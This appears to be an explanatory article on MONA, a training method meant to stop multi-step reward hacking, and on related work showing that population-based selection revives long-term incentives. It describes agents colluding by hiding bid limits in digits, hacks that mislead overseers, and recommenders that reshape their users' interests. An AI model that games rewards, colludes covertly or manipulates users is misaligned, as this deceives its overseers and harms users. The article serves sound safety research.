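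Another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave no clear result. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried ways of colluding, including hiding their limits in the digits of their bids, but always returned to competitive bidding. They also ended up bidding competitively under MONA.

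### What the overseer approves

MONA loses any plan whose value the overseer can't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert players at first thought the move was a mistake, and people understood how good it was only after the game. An overseer would probably have given it low approval, and MONA would have taught the program not to play it. In Go this would only make the program worse, because the rules define winning exactly. But where the reward may be wrong, a surprising plan with a high reward could be either brilliant or a hack. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They proposed it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

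How much a designer gives up depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Basis of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts the result if they finished the task themselves | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Excludes plans the overseer can't see the point of |
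| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | The forecaster may foresee a hack and raise the approval without mentioning it |
| The overseer finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Allows any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

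The test-writing and loan experiments used the second approach, and the frozen decider resembles the fourth.

An overseer who only predicts outcomes can still reward a long-term hack. Filan raised this objection with Lindner, citing the researcher Richard Ngo, who had made it in 2020. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and an overseer rates each paragraph by imagining how the book will turn out. If the overseer imagines a bestseller and doesn't notice that it will be propaganda, the first paragraph gets a high rating. The system can then learn to plan a whole book of propaganda, even though training optimizes each paragraph only for its own rating.

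Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explained the method in a post also titled *MONA*, where commenters raised a related worry. One asked whether an agent that uses a computer would learn actions that look good to its judges but achieve nothing. A reply gave the example of booking a restaurant, where the overseer might carelessly approve a click on "Menu" but would see the mistake at the next step and approve going back. According to the reply, the agent would be inefficient but still useful, and letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action would prevent many such errors.

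This answers the worry about careless approval better than it answers Ngo's example, because the overseer of the booking notices the wrong page at once, while the overseer of the book may never notice the propaganda. MONA's case against Ngo's example has to depend on how hard such a first paragraph is for an agent to discover. If the paragraph gets no credit for the book's eventual effect, the agent has to find one that misleads the overseer on its own.

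Approval can also start to depend on outcomes unintentionally. Farquhar and colleagues describe the recommender that maximises predicted clicks as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment, so Kenton and colleagues' objection to that recommender seems to apply to MONA too. If overseers learn from earlier runs which actions led to high rewards, their approval may come to favour the first step of a hack, even though they never look at the outcome of the run they are judging.

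Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee that the behaviour disappears. The first step of a hack may look best to the overseer for other reasons. An agent may also have goals that differ from its training reward and take a step now that commits its later selves to those goals. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept both possibilities. Training under MONA wouldn't reward the commitment, but it might not remove it.

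### When a program learns to give the approval

The approval in the gridworld came from an exact calculation, which real overseers can't provide. Heath replaced the calculation with two simple classifiers trained on examples. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

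In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it pushed in one box just 11.9% of the time. Most other attempts failed altogether. As Heath points out, an agent that can't do the task has little opportunity to hack. The runs were also short, at 768 to 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations ran only once. It is unclear whether longer training would produce competence, hacking or both.

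Other recent work tries to connect early steps more closely to the final reward. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduces a method that estimates how much each step of a long task contributed to its outcome. Such estimates help when success is easy to define but rewards come late. They would be unsuitable as approval in MONA, because they would give a step credit for the later reward it made possible.

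### Selection among myopic learners

Under MONA, the learning rule does not carry later rewards back to an earlier step, but a second process that decides which learners to keep can still do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this several years before MONA.

Their test game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. These are the rewards:

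| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting raises its reward by 0.5 now and lowers its reward by 1 at the next step. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. A learner that gives no credit for later rewards should still defect, because it counts only the immediate gain, and in this test that is the desired result. An agent that learns to cooperate has learned to give up reward now for more reward later, which its designers tried to prevent.

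Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tunes many learners as they train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After every $T$ steps, the method replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues ranked the learners by their reward on the last step before each replacement.

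Within each interval, the learning rule still pushes every learner towards defecting. But a learner that cooperates steadily ends the interval with 0, while one that defects steadily ends it with −0.5, so selection copies the cooperator. Large populations and short intervals often led to cooperation, because a larger population has more learners to select from and shorter intervals make selection more frequent.

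Cooperation appeared even when selection looked at a single step ($T = 1$). Krueger and colleagues explain this with five learners that change only through selection. All five cooperate until learner 1 starts to defect. Working through the payoffs gives this:

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | Selection copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 over learner 2 |
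| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 over learner 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over learner 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over learner 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over learner 2 |

Krueger and colleagues say that the cycle repeats after the second step. Under the game's payoffs, however, the defectors die out, because defecting increases reward only once and the resulting penalty comes before they can take over. This supports their conclusion more strongly than a repeating cycle would.

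A second test used prediction instead of rewards. A learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. Predicting just over 0.5 for one of them adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but makes the other number perfectly predictable at the next step. Ordinary learners again passed, but learners trained with population-based training often failed.

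The incentive can also return without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, so that its target contained no later reward. If the previous action were equally likely to be defection or cooperation, defecting would be worth $(−0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0$ and cooperating $(−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5$. But the learner tends to repeat itself. Most of its experience of defecting comes from periods when it had also defected the time before, which earns −0.5, and most of its experience of cooperating follows cooperation, which earns 0. The two averages can then be nearly equal. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner went on cooperating most of the time. This happened only when the researchers chose the starting conditions to encourage it. Otherwise, the learner always defected.

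### A recommender that changes its audience

Krueger and colleagues built a simple simulation of a news recommender to see what the same effect might do in practice. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender, a small neural network, learns to predict which article a user will click and puts one article at the top of the page. Showing a user an article increases that type of user's interest in similar articles. Users also become more likely to return if the top article interests them.

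The recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable. In 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training produced higher accuracy sooner. It also changed the mix of users faster and changed their interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

The researchers designed the simulation so that the audience would change somewhat anyway, which makes the comparison at equal accuracy more informative. Recommenders under population-based training had changed their users more than ordinary ones had when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly capable learners could exploit the effect.

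### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which each learner moves to a different copy of the environment at every step. Another learner then receives the later rewards of its actions. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before selection.

The effect appears in the test game with only two learners. If they stay in place, one that always cooperates earns 0 and one that always defects earns −0.5. If they swap places after every step, each plays against the other's last action. The cooperator then earns −1 and the defector earns 0.5, so selection favours defecting.

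Swapping prevented the Q-learning failures and, in most of the tests, brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary learners. With ten learners and selection after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the recommender simulation, swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes in users, and it made learning harder for recommenders without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies come to have different audiences, so a recommender that moves between them meets users whose interests no longer match what it learned elsewhere.

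The 2020 experiments used very small learners. Farquhar and colleagues have since shown with MONA that myopic training can remove multi-step hacks from a language model, but their experiments don't test the effect of selection. They chose training settings that worked for both methods and didn't tune them to any particular measure. A developer who trained many MONA agents and kept the one with the highest total reward would add an outer loop of selection. In the test-writing task, the agents that hacked had higher reward in training but scored lower on the separate tests. Choosing by training reward would therefore favour any agent that had found the hack, whereas the separate tests would favour agents that solved the problems.
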